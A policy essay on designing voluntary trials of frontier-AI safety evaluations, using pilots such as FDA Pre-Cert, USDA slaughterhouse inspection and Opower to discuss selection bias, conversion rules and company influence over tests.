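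On the other hand, officials who write untested rules for a fast-changing technology will probably make more mistakes. If the chance of a bad rule were 60 per cent without a trial and 15 per cent with one, the trial's benefit would be 45. Even if delay caused losses of 40 a year, the trial could last thirteen and a half months before those losses outweighed the benefit. Fast progress is therefore a good reason to keep a trial short, but it doesn't always justify skipping one.

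A delayed start changes the calculation because companies need time to prepare for a new duty anyway. Suppose they need nine months. If a law takes effect eighteen months after it passes, an eighteen-month trial adds only nine months of delay. At the original rate, this delay costs 15, leaving society with a net gain of 10. But the regulator has to be free to act on what it learns. If the law has fixed so much that the trial can cut the chance of a bad rule only to 30 per cent, the trial is worth 10 and society has a net loss of 5.

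In any field, circumstances can change before a long trial ends. From 1996 to 2000 the British government tested Earnings Top-Up, a benefit for low-paid workers without dependent children, in eight areas. During the pilot, a general election brought in a new government, and a new national minimum wage lifted some young people's pay above the level at which they qualified. The government chose other measures instead, so the pilot could no longer inform the decision it was designed for, though Jowell reports that it helped to improve later policies.

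### What volunteers can and cannot show

Jowell distinguishes pilots that measure whether a policy has the intended effect from pilots that test how to deliver it. A voluntary trial of an AI evaluation is mostly about delivery. It can answer three practical questions:

- **Does the test measure the risk?** Assessors can run it on models whose abilities they already know, and see whether the scores match.
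- **What does it cost?** Companies and assessors can record staff time, computing costs and any delay to a product's release.
- **Can assessors deliver it?** The organiser can count how many evaluations finish on time, note where assessors lacked the access they needed, and have two teams examine the same model.

Early runs will probably be slow and expensive because everyone is still learning, so later runs are a better guide to what a permanent requirement would cost. Civil servants told Jowell about pilots that were so short they wrongly suggested a policy had failed.

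A trial can also compare versions of a rule. When the British government piloted an allowance for 16-to-19-year-olds who stayed in education, it tested several variants and found that paying the student worked better than paying the parent. An AI regulator could give some assessors deeper access to a model than others and see whether those with deeper access find more.

Volunteers can't show how unwilling companies would behave under compulsion. An unwilling company might hand over only what the law strictly requires, dispute whether the law covers it, or tune a model to pass the test. The organiser can get a partial answer by asking a separate team to try to cheat the test during the trial. Laws in force elsewhere may also provide some evidence.

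It would also be hard to show that the requirement reduces serious harm. There are few frontier developers, and the worst incidents are rare, so a regulator would struggle to find a meaningful comparison group. Legislators would still have to choose the threshold, because how much risk the public should accept is a political judgement.

### Writing the conversion rule

Jowell recommended that departments state a pilot's purpose in advance and have a way to adapt or abandon the policy afterwards. One pilot he praised, the Lord Chancellor's Department's test of salaried public defenders in England, came close to having a conversion rule. The department made no promise to extend the scheme unless the benefits outweighed the costs. A conversion rule should go further and state the figures, the date of the decision and the body that will make it.

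Suppose an agency is trying out a test of whether frontier models can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack. It invites companies to enter ten models, and has two teams examine each model separately and answer yes or no. Its conversion rule might be:

- If the teams agree on at least nine models, and a typical evaluation costs less than $500,000, the agency will propose a binding requirement within three months.
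- If the teams agree on seven or eight, or the cost is higher, the agency will revise the test and repeat the trial once, within six months.
- If the teams agree on six or fewer, the agency will drop this test, publish its reasons and propose another way of dealing with the risk.
- If companies enter fewer than eight models, the agency will treat the trial as inconclusive and decide on other evidence within three months.

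The figures for agreement are high because two teams tossing coins would agree on about five models out of ten. The agency would also need to check the test on models with known abilities, since two teams can agree and both be wrong.

The rule on low turnout stops companies from blocking a requirement by staying away. The promise to address the risk another way serves a similar purpose. If a failed trial meant no regulation at all, a company that opposed regulation would gain from cooperating badly or exaggerating its costs.

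If the requirement needs a new law, the agency cannot promise to impose it, but it can commit to publishing the results and sending the legislature a recommendation by a fixed date. The agency should also say who may end the trial early and on what grounds. A serious incident might justify acting before the trial is over, but Jowell warned that early results can mislead.

This matters because the calculation above assumed that the government would act on whatever the trial found. If there is only an even chance that it will, the trial is worth 12.5 instead of 25, and the break-even point falls from fifteen months to seven and a half.

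### Pilots that promote a decision already taken

Officials sometimes hold a pilot after they have made up their minds. Jowell thought a pilot was redundant if the policy was effectively "cast in stone", but he understood why it happened. A minister who has promised a policy in an election manifesto has little to gain from research that finds flaws in it. He also described the opposite abuse, in which a government uses a pilot to put off a controversial decision, hoping the problem will go away.

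*The multiple purposes of policy piloting and their consequences* (Ettelt, Mays and Allen, 2015) examines three English health and social care pilots from the mid-2000s. It draws on more than 50 policy documents and on interviews with 31 officials, evaluators and local managers.

One pilot tested giving people who needed social care a budget to buy their own services. Thirteen local authorities took part, and evaluators randomly assigned people to receive a budget or to continue with ordinary services for six months. Less than a year into the programme, a new minister announced that individual budgets would become national policy. Local staff then had to prepare for the national scheme while explaining to some clients why they could not have a budget yet.

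Another pilot tested technology for monitoring patients at home, in a randomised trial with more than 6,000 participants. The trial made sense only if nobody yet knew whether the technology worked. But the health department was also paying for a network that encouraged local health services to consider investing in the technology.

In the third pilot, 29 local partnerships set up more than 600 projects to keep older people out of hospital. Officials first wanted to learn how different projects worked. By the time they asked the evaluators to measure the effect of the whole programme, it was too late to select control groups.

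Ettelt and colleagues identify four purposes in these pilots: running an experiment, starting to implement a policy, demonstrating it to others, and learning how to make it work. Each can be legitimate, but they require different participants. A government that wants to demonstrate a policy will choose the most capable participants, whereas an experiment needs participants similar to those the policy will cover.

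The researchers conclude that policymakers used the pilots mainly to promote government policy and used the evaluations to win over critics. Three pilots from one sector can't show how common this is. But all three had unusually thorough evaluations by independent academics, which suggests that good research alone does not prevent the problem.

*Advice on commissioning external academic evaluations of policy pilots* (Ettelt and Mays, 2015) lists clarifying the reason for the pilot as its first consideration. Officials can do this by naming a result that would make them drop the requirement. If they can't think of one, they should call the exercise early implementation, though it may still be useful for training assessors.

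### Companies that volunteer to prevent a law

Companies may have their own reasons for wanting a voluntary scheme. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) presents an economic model in which companies can prevent regulation by restraining themselves first. This works in the model because campaigning for a law is costly.

Suppose a law would be worth 50 to the public, and campaigning for it would cost 20. The public would gain 30 overall, so the campaign is worthwhile. Now suppose companies voluntarily provide protection worth 31. The law would add only 19, which is less than the cost of the campaign, so nobody campaigns and the companies avoid the stricter law.

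The public can still gain from voluntary measures. In this example it ends up with 31 instead of 30, and the companies gain too if the measures cost them less than the law would have. Maxwell and colleagues set out the conditions under which self-regulation leaves some people better off and nobody worse off, once the costs of influencing policy are included.

They also found that companies cut their releases of toxic chemicals when the threat of regulation increased. They measured this threat indirectly, by membership in conservation groups. Places where more people join such groups may differ in other ways that affect pollution.

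The argument is harder to apply to a voluntary AI trial. In the model, companies prevent the law by giving the public real protection. A company that joins a trial has agreed only to undergo an evaluation, which may cost it much less than fixing what the assessors find. If legislators then conclude that the problem is under control, the company has avoided a law without giving the public much protection. The public will also find it hard to judge how much protection it is getting if the results are secret.

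When a voluntary scheme has no law behind it, companies didn't necessarily prevent one. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, argues that governments may turn to weak voluntary agreements because political opposition has already ruled out anything stronger. Some companies may want a strict rule. Innes and Sam (2008) list raising rivals' costs among the possible motives for voluntary pollution cuts, along with attracting fewer inspections and avoiding boycotts.

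An organiser can write the conversion rule to allow for the possibility that voluntary action will be enough. The agency could recommend postponing a law if every frontier developer completes the evaluation and fixes the serious problems for two releases in a row, and commit to recommending a law as soon as one of them stops. This is more realistic for frontier models than for most products because so few companies make them.

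### The FDA's Pre-Cert pilot

In July 2017, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, began a pilot for software that is itself a medical device, such as an app that helps diagnose a disease. After five years, the FDA concluded that it lacked the legal powers to put the approach it had piloted into practice.

FDA normally reviews such products individually, under a 1976 legal framework that was not written for software that developers update frequently. FDA therefore wanted to examine the company as well as the product. A company that did well in an "excellence appraisal" of how it developed and maintained software would get a shorter review for its products, and would then monitor how they performed in use.

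In September 2017 FDA chose nine companies for its software precertification pilot. Citeline's *'Excellence' In Health-Software Design* names Apple, Samsung, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Roche and the start-up Pear Therapeutics among them. FDA's closing report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), attributes the small number to the Paperwork Reduction Act, which requires a federal agency to get approval from the White House budget office before asking ten or more people or organisations the same questions.

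According to Citeline's *US FDA's Software Pre-Cert Program*, at least one medical technology group raised the question of legal powers during the pilot, arguing that FDA should get approval from Congress before launching the full programme.

#### Testing the shorter review

In 2019 FDA published a two-part test plan. In the first part, staff rechecked products the agency had already reviewed to see whether the shorter review would have given the same assurance. Mulero (2019), in *FDA Validates Streamlined Review of SaMD Under PreCert Pilot*, reports that FDA said the results supported the shorter review.

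The closing report, which is more cautious, says reviewers could work with either a simple statement that a company had passed its appraisal or a detailed report on the appraisal. Summaries between the two raised more questions than they answered, especially for reviewers who had not seen the appraisals.

For the second part, FDA asked for volunteers with new products. It planned to put each product through the ordinary review and compare the decision with a mock application based on the shorter review. FDA's *Digital Health Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Program* told volunteers that they would not receive precertification during the tests. This protected patients because the ordinary review still decided whether a product could go on sale.

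The second part faced legal obstacles. FDA could formally use the new approach only for products on its "De Novo" route, which is for new types of device. With nine companies taking part, this left very few products to test. A De Novo decision also creates a category with its own requirements, which apply to any later device that is substantially equivalent, whoever makes it. FDA therefore could not confine the experiment's effects to the companies that had volunteered.

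FDA also had no power to demand information beyond what the law already required. Participants volunteered a lot of information, but in such different forms that the agency struggled to develop a method it could repeat across companies.

#### What FDA concluded

Some of the difficulties came from FDA's own choices. It did not set criteria for the first appraisals because it was wary of restricting their design too early, so the findings were too vague to support regulatory decisions. FDA eventually collected 250 indicators and metrics from the pilot and other sources, and sorted the commonly used ones into nine categories, including complaints, defects and security. It concluded that any future scheme would have to define in advance what it was measuring.

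FDA closed the pilot in September 2022, said the approach was not practical under its current powers, and asked for new legislation. Silverman, a former head of device compliance at FDA, argued in *Digital Health Precertification* that the idea deserved a second attempt with more support from Congress.

The original idea would have needed more work even if Congress had granted FDA new powers. FDA also found that appraising a company could not replace separate checks on clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. Even for low-risk devices, it was not ready to say when an appraisal alone would be enough.

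In the pilot, FDA learned more about a company from data on how well its processes worked than from its written procedures. In-person appraisals were more in-depth than remote ones, but remote ones were still valuable.

FDA could have discovered some of the legal obstacles before enrolling anyone, because the limit on identical questions and the effect of a De Novo decision were matters of existing law. Yet in its 2020 update, FDA still listed identifying what statutory authority it needed as a task for the assessment stage, after it had built and revised the programme. Before a trial starts, an organiser should check that it can legally recruit enough participants, get the same information from each of them, and keep the results from binding companies outside the trial.

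Spending five years on a trial did less harm here than it would for frontier AI. FDA kept reviewing devices in the ordinary way, so the yearly harm from delay in the calculation above would have been low. A country with no compulsory testing of frontier models has no ordinary review to rely on during a trial.

### FDA's proposed pilot of AI in clinical trials

In April 2026 the FDA asked for comments on a new pilot to explore how AI could improve early-phase clinical trials of drugs. Companies might use AI to help choose doses, monitor safety or decide whether a study should go ahead. The pilot concerns the use of AI in drug development rather than a safety evaluation that might become compulsory, but it raised similar questions about purpose.

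*FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that almost 240 organisations had responded when it was published on 1 July. The biotechnology trade group BIO could not tell whether FDA mainly wanted to develop clinical trials that share data in real time or to promote AI tools more broadly. It warned that poorly defined metrics and success criteria could discourage companies from taking part. PhRMA, which represents drug companies, asked how FDA would protect trade secrets and urged it to use what it had learned from earlier pilots.

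These groups' members have a commercial interest in how the pilot turns out, but the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy had similar concerns. It asked which regulatory gap FDA was trying to close and questioned whether three to six months was long enough to produce the information the agency wanted. FDA had suggested that companies could save time by adapting projects already under way, so the institute asked for guidance on which parts of those projects would be suitable.

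Duke-Margolis also proposed that FDA use the same few measures across the pilot, including the efficiency of the trial, the quality and speed of decisions, and the validity of the AI system. This would make it easier to compare companies' results, which FDA had found difficult in Pre-Cert.

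## Choosing participants and allowing for who volunteers

Even with clearer measures, the FDA would have learned little from companies like Apple and Roche about how a five-person software company would cope with an excellence appraisal.

Companies volunteer for several reasons, most of which set them apart from companies that stay away. A company that expects to pass can get good publicity at little risk, while one that expects to fail would be giving the regulator evidence against itself. Taking part requires people to prepare documents and answer assessors' questions, and a small company may have nobody to spare. Some companies join because they want to influence the eventual rule. These companies may be well or badly prepared for the rule, but they probably have a policy team and strong opinions about regulation.

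The resulting error can go in either direction. In *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, Allcott (2015) points out that an organisation willing to try a new programme may already run several good ones, and so gain less from the new one than others would. An AI company with thorough internal testing might likewise learn almost nothing from an outside evaluation. If most volunteers were like this, the organiser would overestimate how many companies can pass and underestimate how many hidden faults the evaluation would find at other companies.

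### How far weighting can correct the results

Suppose a rule will cover 100 companies, of which 20 are leaders. If all 100 took the evaluation, 90 per cent of the leaders and 40 per cent of the others would pass. That is 18 leaders and 32 others, so the true pass rate is 50 per cent.

Now suppose ten companies from each group volunteer, and that they are typical of their groups. Nine leaders and four others pass, so the pass rate is 13 out of 20, or 65 per cent. This figure is too high because leaders make up half of the volunteers but only a fifth of the companies the rule will cover.

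The organiser can correct this by weighting each group's result by its share of the whole population:

0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 40% = 50%

This works only if the volunteers are typical of their groups. Suppose instead that the ten others who came forward were the best prepared of the eighty, and that six of them pass. The weighted estimate is then

0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60% = 66%

Weighting lowered the estimate from 75 per cent, but it is still 16 points too high. The seventy others that stayed away would have passed only 37 per cent of the time, and the organiser has no record of them. An agency that relied on the estimate would prepare for 34 failures when there would be 50, and might not have enough assessors for all the retests.

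Weighting also increases the effect of chance on the estimate. Each of the ten volunteers from the larger group represents eight companies, so one unexpected pass raises the estimate by eight percentage points.

An organiser can avoid assumptions about the companies that didn't volunteer by giving a range. If 20 of 100 companies volunteer and 15 of them pass, the true pass rate could be anywhere from 15 per cent (if all the absent companies would fail) to 95 per cent (if they would all pass). This range is too wide to help much with planning, but it shows how much any narrower estimate depends on a guess about untested companies.

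### Early results from an energy-saving programme

Allcott could measure this kind of error because one American programme repeated the same trial many times. The company Opower posts letters to households, comparing their electricity use with their neighbours' and suggesting ways to save. Electricity companies decided whether to buy the service, and a random draw then determined which customers received the letters. By February 2013, 111 of these trials had covered 8.6 million households and 58 electricity companies.

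Each trial gave a reliable answer for the customers in it. Allcott tested whether the first ten could predict the results of the next 101. In the first ten, the letters cut electricity use by about 1.7 per cent. Using detailed data on 508,000 of these households, he applied two standard methods to adjust for differences between the early and later sites, such as the share of homes with electric heating. The predictions were still 0.41 and 0.66 percentage points too high. The later sites saved an average of 1.26 per cent, so a planner would have overestimated the savings by a third to a half. For a national programme, the error would have been worth $560 million to $920 million of electricity in the first year.

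One of the adjustments made the prediction worse. Homes with electric heating had saved more in the early trials, and the later sites had far more of them, so the adjustment raised the forecast. Actual savings were lower, for reasons the household data did not capture.

Allcott traced part of the decline to which electricity companies joined first. Those in richer and more environmentally minded areas tended to join early, and their customers responded more strongly to the letters. Investor-owned companies were slower to join and tended to achieve smaller savings. Many companies also began with the customers who used the most electricity and extended the programme to others later. An AI company makes a similar choice when it decides which of its models to enter in a trial, so the organiser should choose instead, for example by asking for the company's most recent release.

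Opower's founders approached between 50 and 100 electricity companies to sign up the first ten. It made sense for those companies to start where the letters would work best, and doing so did not require bad faith.

Allcott also describes a more serious case, from medicine. Two large trials in the 1990s tested surgery on a hardened artery in the neck. Only experienced hospitals and surgeons with low death rates could take part. The results were good and use of the operation nearly doubled, but researchers later found significantly higher death rates at hospitals that had not been in the trials. For some patients at those hospitals, drugs might have been the better treatment. Trial results for an AI evaluation could mislead in the same way if the trial used the few most experienced assessors and the later rule had to rely on whoever was available.

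### How China chose its test sites

China's central government often tries out a policy in selected provinces, cities or counties before deciding whether to adopt it nationally. Wang and Yang (2021), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, collected 19,812 government documents and identified 633 of these experiments from 1980 to 2020. The National Development and Reform Commission, which coordinates many of them, says that test sites should be fairly representative.

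For each experiment, Wang and Yang compared income per person inside and outside the test sites in the year before it began. The test sites were richer on average in 80.7 per cent of the experiments, compared with the half or so expected by chance. The difference was statistically significant in roughly half of all the experiments. The carbon trading experiment, for instance, began in 2011 in five major cities and two provinces, all among the most developed places in the country.

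Of the experiments intended for the whole country, 270 let local governments volunteer, at least in part, and in the other 324 ministries assigned the sites. The sites passed the researchers' test of representativeness in 36.3 per cent of the experiments open to volunteers and 61.4 per cent of the assigned ones. Some of this gap may be statistical, because differences are easier to detect in larger samples, and the experiments open to volunteers had about 31 sites on average, compared with about 12 for the assigned ones.

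Assigning experiments to provinces also introduced bias. The ministry assigned 28.8 per cent more experiments to a province when a minister had previously worked there. A regulator that chooses participants therefore needs a published selection rule, or it may pick the companies its staff know best.

Wang and Yang also found that local governments spent about 5 per cent more on the relevant policy area during an experiment, and that the increase was larger where the local leader had better prospects of promotion. When a policy went national, the places that had not been test sites made no similar increase. The extra spending would distort the results even in a perfectly representative sample. An AI company could similarly put its best engineers on the trial and leave later evaluations to junior staff. The organiser can check for this by recording who worked on each evaluation and for how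 long, then repeating the evaluation on a later model, when the company has less reason to impress anyone.

The central government only partly allowed for these distortions. It was more likely to adopt a policy nationally if the test sites were richer, or if they happened to receive extra money from land sales during the experiment, although this money had nothing to do with the policy's merits. Once a policy was adopted nationally, places that resembled the test sites benefited more from it.

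These figures come from the 2021 working paper. In the published version, Wang and Yang (2025) report the same three general findings about selection, effort and interpretation. They did not compare China's record with what would have happened if it had adopted policies without trials, so their results are a reason to improve trials but don't show that China would have done better without them.

### Volunteer slaughterhouses in the United States

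In the late 1990s the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) began testing a new way of inspecting chickens and pigs at slaughterhouses. Under the traditional system, government inspectors examined every carcass for disease and contamination. In the pilot, the slaughterhouse's own employees did the first check, and a smaller number of government inspectors monitored their work. USDA intended to propose the new system for the whole country if it performed at least as well as the old one.

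The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programmes for Congress, reviewed a USDA pilot of a new inspection system in *Weaknesses in Meat and Poultry Inspection Pilot Should Be Addressed Before Implementation* (2001). By then, 11 chicken plants and 3 hog plants had volunteered for both phases of the pilot, in which a contractor measured results under the old system and then under the new one. USDA had not selected the chicken plants at random, and they did not include every plant size or every chicken-producing region. GAO concluded that the results could not be generalised to all American chicken plants.

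The pilot also had no control group. Many of the plants added antimicrobial rinses after the project began, and without comparable plants outside the pilot, nobody could tell whether cleaner chicken was due to the new inspections or the rinses.

USDA replied that it was difficult to run this kind of experiment without volunteers. That was reasonable for the plants that had to change how they worked. But USDA already had inspectors in every slaughterhouse and could have taken the same measurements at ordinary plants without changing anything there. An AI regulator would rarely have this advantage, because it has no staff inside companies that decline to take part.

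The pilot continued for more than a decade. In 2011 USDA reported on 20 chicken plants and concluded that the new system would be at least as safe as the old one. This time there was a comparison group, and GAO lists 64 similar plants outside the pilot from 2006 to 2010. A comparison group can show that the volunteers did better than other plants, but not whether they would have done better without the pilot. GAO's *Food Safety* (2013) found that the 2011 report had limitations and that USDA had not thoroughly evaluated the pilots over time, although it had said it would.

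In early 2012, according to The Western Producer, USDA proposed extending the system to all poultry plants in the country. The proposal included turkeys, although only five turkey plants had taken part. The Poultry Site's *USDA Comes under Fire over Poultry Inspection* (2013) reports that USDA never evaluated the turkey pilot because the sample was so small, yet cited its experience with that pilot to support the rule. In The Hagstrom Report's *USDA will not withdraw poultry rule despite GAO criticism*, the official in charge of food safety defended the proposal, saying it rested on more than the pilots. That may well be true, but an agency can't use a group of participants as evidence that the system works for them if the group is too small to evaluate.

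Meat+Poultry's *FSIS does not deter repeat FMIA violators* describes an inspector general's report on hog slaughter, in which three of the ten plants with the most recorded violations were in the pilot, including the plant with the most. Only five hog plants had joined. They were large and the pilot allowed them to run faster lines, so they may have had more opportunities to break a rule. Poor performers might also have volunteered, or the new system might have worked badly. It is hard to choose between these explanations without comparable figures from before each plant joined.

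### Recruiting a better sample

An organiser can do more than wait for applications. The table compares four ways of bringing in companies that would not otherwise take part.

| Method | Main costs | Legal power needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Quotas for each type of company** | Extra months of recruiting, and perhaps some empty places | None beyond permission to hold the trial |
| **Paid places for small or weak performers** | Companies' staff time and legal advice, on top of the assessors' work | Authority to spend public money in this way |
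| **Random invitation** | A complete list of companies, and time to pursue those that decline | None to invite a company; a statute to compel it |
| **Testing products already on sale, without the maker's consent** | The price of the product or of access to it, and extra work because the maker gives no help | A customer's right to use the product, and possibly protection against claims that the assessor broke the terms of use |

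Quotas are the cheapest of these. In the example of 100 companies, the organiser could reserve four places for leaders and sixteen for others. This would give the sample the right proportions, and a single lucky pass would matter less with sixteen companies from the larger group instead of ten. But if the keenest of the others fill the sixteen places and pass 60 per cent of the time, the overall pass rate is again 66 per cent, because a quota controls only the characteristics the organiser has thought of. The UK's net zero pilot appealed more broadly and asked owners for buildings they expected to fail, which at least addressed the reason people were holding back.

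Payment helps companies that lack staff to take part. If taking part uses $150,000 worth of a small company's time, paying for ten such companies costs $1.5 million. France's OBEC paid for the assessments themselves, and in Denmark a foundation's grants clearly helped to fill the trial. Money is less likely to persuade a company that is afraid of failing, since a bad result could cost it far more than the payment. The organiser should pay the same amount whatever the result, because a bonus for passing would attract companies that expect to pass, and the trial already has too many of those.

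#### Following up on refusals

Inviting companies at random does not remove selection effects if some kinds of company are more likely to accept than others. Suppose the organiser invites 50 of the 100 companies at random, reaching 10 leaders and 40 others. All 10 leaders accept, but only 10 of the others do. The trial then has 10 of each, as it did when it relied on volunteers.

Allcott recounts that when the US government evaluated job training under a 1982 law, the evaluators hoped to choose training centres at random within twenty groups defined by size, region and quality. They approached 200 centres, and 16 eventually agreed to take part.

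The advantage of inviting companies at random is that the organiser knows who said no, and can go back to some of them. Suppose the ten willing companies from the larger group pass 60 per cent of the time. The organiser then picks six of the thirty refusers at random and persuades them to take part, perhaps by paying them. Two of the six pass. The willing companies represent a quarter of the larger group and the refusers three-quarters, so the group's pass rate is

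0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 33% = 40%

The weighted calculation then gives 50 per cent for all 100 companies, which is the right answer. The estimate is fragile, because one more pass among the six would raise it by ten percentage points, so a real trial would need a larger group. Spending money on a few refusers would still usually be better than spending it on more enthusiasts, since the organiser knows least about the refusers.

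If some companies still decline when offered payment, the organiser can ask them for a few facts, such as their size, whether they already use outside assessors and why they said no, and publish these alongside the results.

#### Testing without consent

Assessors can get some AI products for testing almost as easily as they can buy bicycle helmets in a shop. Anyone with suitable computers can download and run an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the numerical parameters that make it work. Customers can pay to use many other models over the internet.

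But an outside assessor sees only what a customer sees. It can't examine a model that a company uses only internally, and it can't tell whether a refusal to help with a cyberattack comes from the model or from a separate filter that the company could switch off. The company's terms of use may also forbid attempts to get around its safeguards, and the company could close the assessor's account. This kind of testing therefore can't replace a trial audit, which needs documents and interviews.

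To check whether the volunteers are representative, the organiser could run a simple outside test on every product it can obtain, then run the full evaluation on the volunteers alone. If the volunteers score much higher than everyone else on the outside test, they are probably unrepresentative in the full evaluation too. If the scores are similar, that is some reassurance, but only about what the outside test measures.

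A legislature could go further and let the regulator assign companies to the trial. The Chinese evidence suggests that this would give a more representative sample, provided the regulator doesn't choose its favourites. But the trial would no longer be voluntary, and companies forced to take part may help less in finding the test's faults.

### Who the EU's AI sandboxes attract

The European Union's AI Act uses two of these methods, preferential places and free places. It requires every member state to establish at least one regulatory sandbox for AI systems that are not yet on the market. The main users will probably be companies planning to sell "high-risk" systems, such as software that filters job applicants, which must meet legal requirements before they go on the market. Taking part is voluntary, and authorities must offer broad and equal access while giving priority to the EU's start-ups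 and smaller companies (Ahern, 2025, *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*). At least the core services must also be free for these companies, according to *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025).

These rules should bring in companies that can't afford much legal advice and that a regulator would otherwise have trouble hearing from. Buscemi and colleagues expect small companies to want legal certainty, credibility and a faster route to market. They think large companies will join to get independent assurance and show that they innovate responsibly, and companies with unusual products will join because it is unclear how the law applies to those products.

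The selection effect may differ from one group to another. A large company that wants to demonstrate its responsibility will probably choose a product it is proud of, while a small company may apply because it is stuck on how to comply. A regulator that pooled their results could conclude that small companies are much worse at complying than they are, because the small companies that understood the rules had no reason to apply.

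Ahern gives several reasons why companies might stay out of the sandboxes altogether. They may worry about confidentiality. Completing a sandbox doesn't give a company's product a legal presumption of compliance with the Act, and the company could instead follow the technical standards and assessment procedures that the Act provides for everyone. Ahern also argues that the sandboxes cannot relax the legal rules for participants. Buscemi and colleagues, who describe their reading of the law as provisional, think authorities may sometimes grant temporary exemptions, for example from some documentation duties. The disagreement matters for recruitment because relief from a rule is most valuable to a company that would struggle to meet it.

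Ahern warns that companies could choose whichever sandbox suits them best if national authorities interpret the Act differently. A country with a reputation for leniency might then attract weak applicants from elsewhere, and its authority would learn little about its own companies. Authorities could reduce this problem by recording the same information about every applicant, including those they reject and those that withdraw, so that the EU could look at all the sandboxes together.

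### When only a handful of companies build frontier models

Sandboxes for high-risk systems could draw on many companies, while a trial for frontier models might involve nearly every developer. This would leave less uncertainty about those that don't volunteer. Suppose there are seven developers, six take part and five of them pass. The true pass rate for all seven is then between 71 and 86 per cent, depending on whether the seventh would have passed, whereas in the example of 100 companies it could have been anywhere from 15 to 95 per cent. An American agency could also ask all seven the same questions without reaching the limit of ten that kept Pre-Cert so small.

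A pass rate isn't very informative with so few companies, however. Even though five of the other six passed, most of the danger may lie with the seventh developer if it has the most capable model or the weakest safeguards. The agency should report results for each company and describe what it knows about the absent developer from public documents and any outside tests of its products.

Results from six of the seven developers may also be a poor guide to the future, because the rule will apply to companies that haven't yet built a frontier model. These companies are likely to have smaller safety teams and less experience with assessors. The later companies in Opower's trials had different owners and customers from the early ones, and their results were worse. A trial could prepare for this by including one or two companies just below the frontier. Their models may lack the relevant dangerous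 abilities, but information about their costs and the quality of their records would still be useful.

#### Results that identify the company

An organiser can publish totals and keep each company's result private when there are a hundred participants, but this is almost impossible with seven. If the agency reports that one unnamed model failed and adds the month of its release or a detail of how it works, an expert could probably identify it.

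Even an average can reveal one company's data. Suppose the agency publishes an average cost of $400,000 per evaluation for seven companies, or $2.8 million in total. One company then withdraws its data, and the agency revises the average to $350,000 for the remaining six, or $2.1 million in total. Anyone who knows which company withdrew can subtract the totals to find that its evaluation cost $700,000.

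The agency should not promise anonymity that it can't deliver. It could tell companies from the start that it will publish named results. Or it could give individual results only to the officials and legislators who will decide on the binding requirement, and publish what it learned about the test, such as how often two teams agreed. Naming the companies gives the public more information, but it may deter companies that expect to do badly.

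#### The power to walk away

In a trial with a hundred companies, the organiser can usually let one leave. A frontier developer has more leverage because its departure could remove the most important model from the trial. It can threaten to leave unless it gets a later start or fewer questions, and the organiser may be tempted to agree.

The conversion rule can make this worse. If the agency announces that the trial will count only if a particular company takes part, it gives that company a veto. If it sets a minimum number of models without naming them, the trial could meet the target without including the model that prompted it. One solution is for the agency to list the models it wants in advance and state that, if any are missing, it will say so publicly and decide about them on other evidence by the same date. A company that stayed out would then gain no delay and would lose its chance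 to show that the test is flawed or too expensive.

The agency can also offer every developer the same terms and publish them before anyone joins. A company that wants an exception would then have to request it for all its competitors too. The developers could still jointly refuse to take part unless the agency changed the test itself, and coordinating this is easier for seven companies than for a hundred.

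## Keeping assessed companies from setting their own test

If developers jointly refuse a test until the agency changes it, they may have found a real fault, or they may just want a test they can pass. The agency may be unable to tell which, so it needs a way to use the companies' knowledge without giving them control of the result.

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) observe in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that frontier developers largely decide what an evaluation covers, who carries it out, who pays for it, what the public sees and how to interpret the findings. All four authors belong to a foundation for independent evaluation, so they have a stake in changing this, but evaluators' own publications support their account. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, said in a note on its evaluation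 of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post.

### Six roles a company can hold

A company can take part in a trial of its own product in six ways, some much riskier than others.

| Role | What the company's participation adds | How it can bend the result | A limit that keeps most of the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Supplying the product** | The assessor gets the real product, with technical help | The company enters its best product, or a version it will never sell | The organiser names the product and version, and later checks that customers get the same one |
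| **Proposing tests** | Knowledge of weaknesses that outsiders might not think of | The company proposes tests it already passes and leaves out risks it handles badly | Anyone may propose tests, but the organiser chooses and keeps some of them secret |
| **Choosing or paying the assessor** | Money, and perhaps an assessor who understands the product | Assessors who want more work have a reason to be lenient | The organiser assigns the assessor and pays a fixed fee from a common fund |
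| **Setting the threshold** | Evidence on what is achievable and what it costs | The pass mark drifts towards whatever current products achieve | Companies submit evidence, and the organiser sets the threshold before seeing their results |
| **Editing the report** | Corrections of fact, and protection for trade secrets | Bad findings disappear or lose their force | The company may correct facts and request cuts on listed grounds; the assessor has the last word and marks the cuts |
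| **Judging whether the trial succeeded** | First-hand knowledge of the burden | A company that opposes the rule calls the trial a failure | The organiser applies its conversion rule and publishes the companies' views alongside |

A reader can apply the table to a real scheme by listing who holds each role. Under the US bicycle helmet rule, the maker of an adult helmet supplies the product and may also test it, but the commission sets the drop test and the 300 g limit. A dishonest manufacturer could misreport a reading but couldn't change the limit. California's SB 53 lets frontier developers design their own risk management, so they also have a large say in how much risk is acceptable.

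If a company chooses its own tests, the score can mislead people even when the assessor is completely honest. Suppose there are 20 sound tests for a certain risk, and a model would pass 14 of them. If the organiser draws ten at random, the model will pass about seven, but if the company picks the ten, it can choose only tests the model would pass. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists a related decision, the choice of which risks to evaluate, among those that should be free of conflicts of interest.

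Companies' proposals can still improve a test. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) points out that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. Such tests could easily miss what a model can do when it works for hours with software tools. OpenAI hopes its recommendations will inform emerging standards, which is legitimate if others can also make proposals and somebody else decides. But an organiser that simply adopted the playbook would be letting an assessed company write the method.

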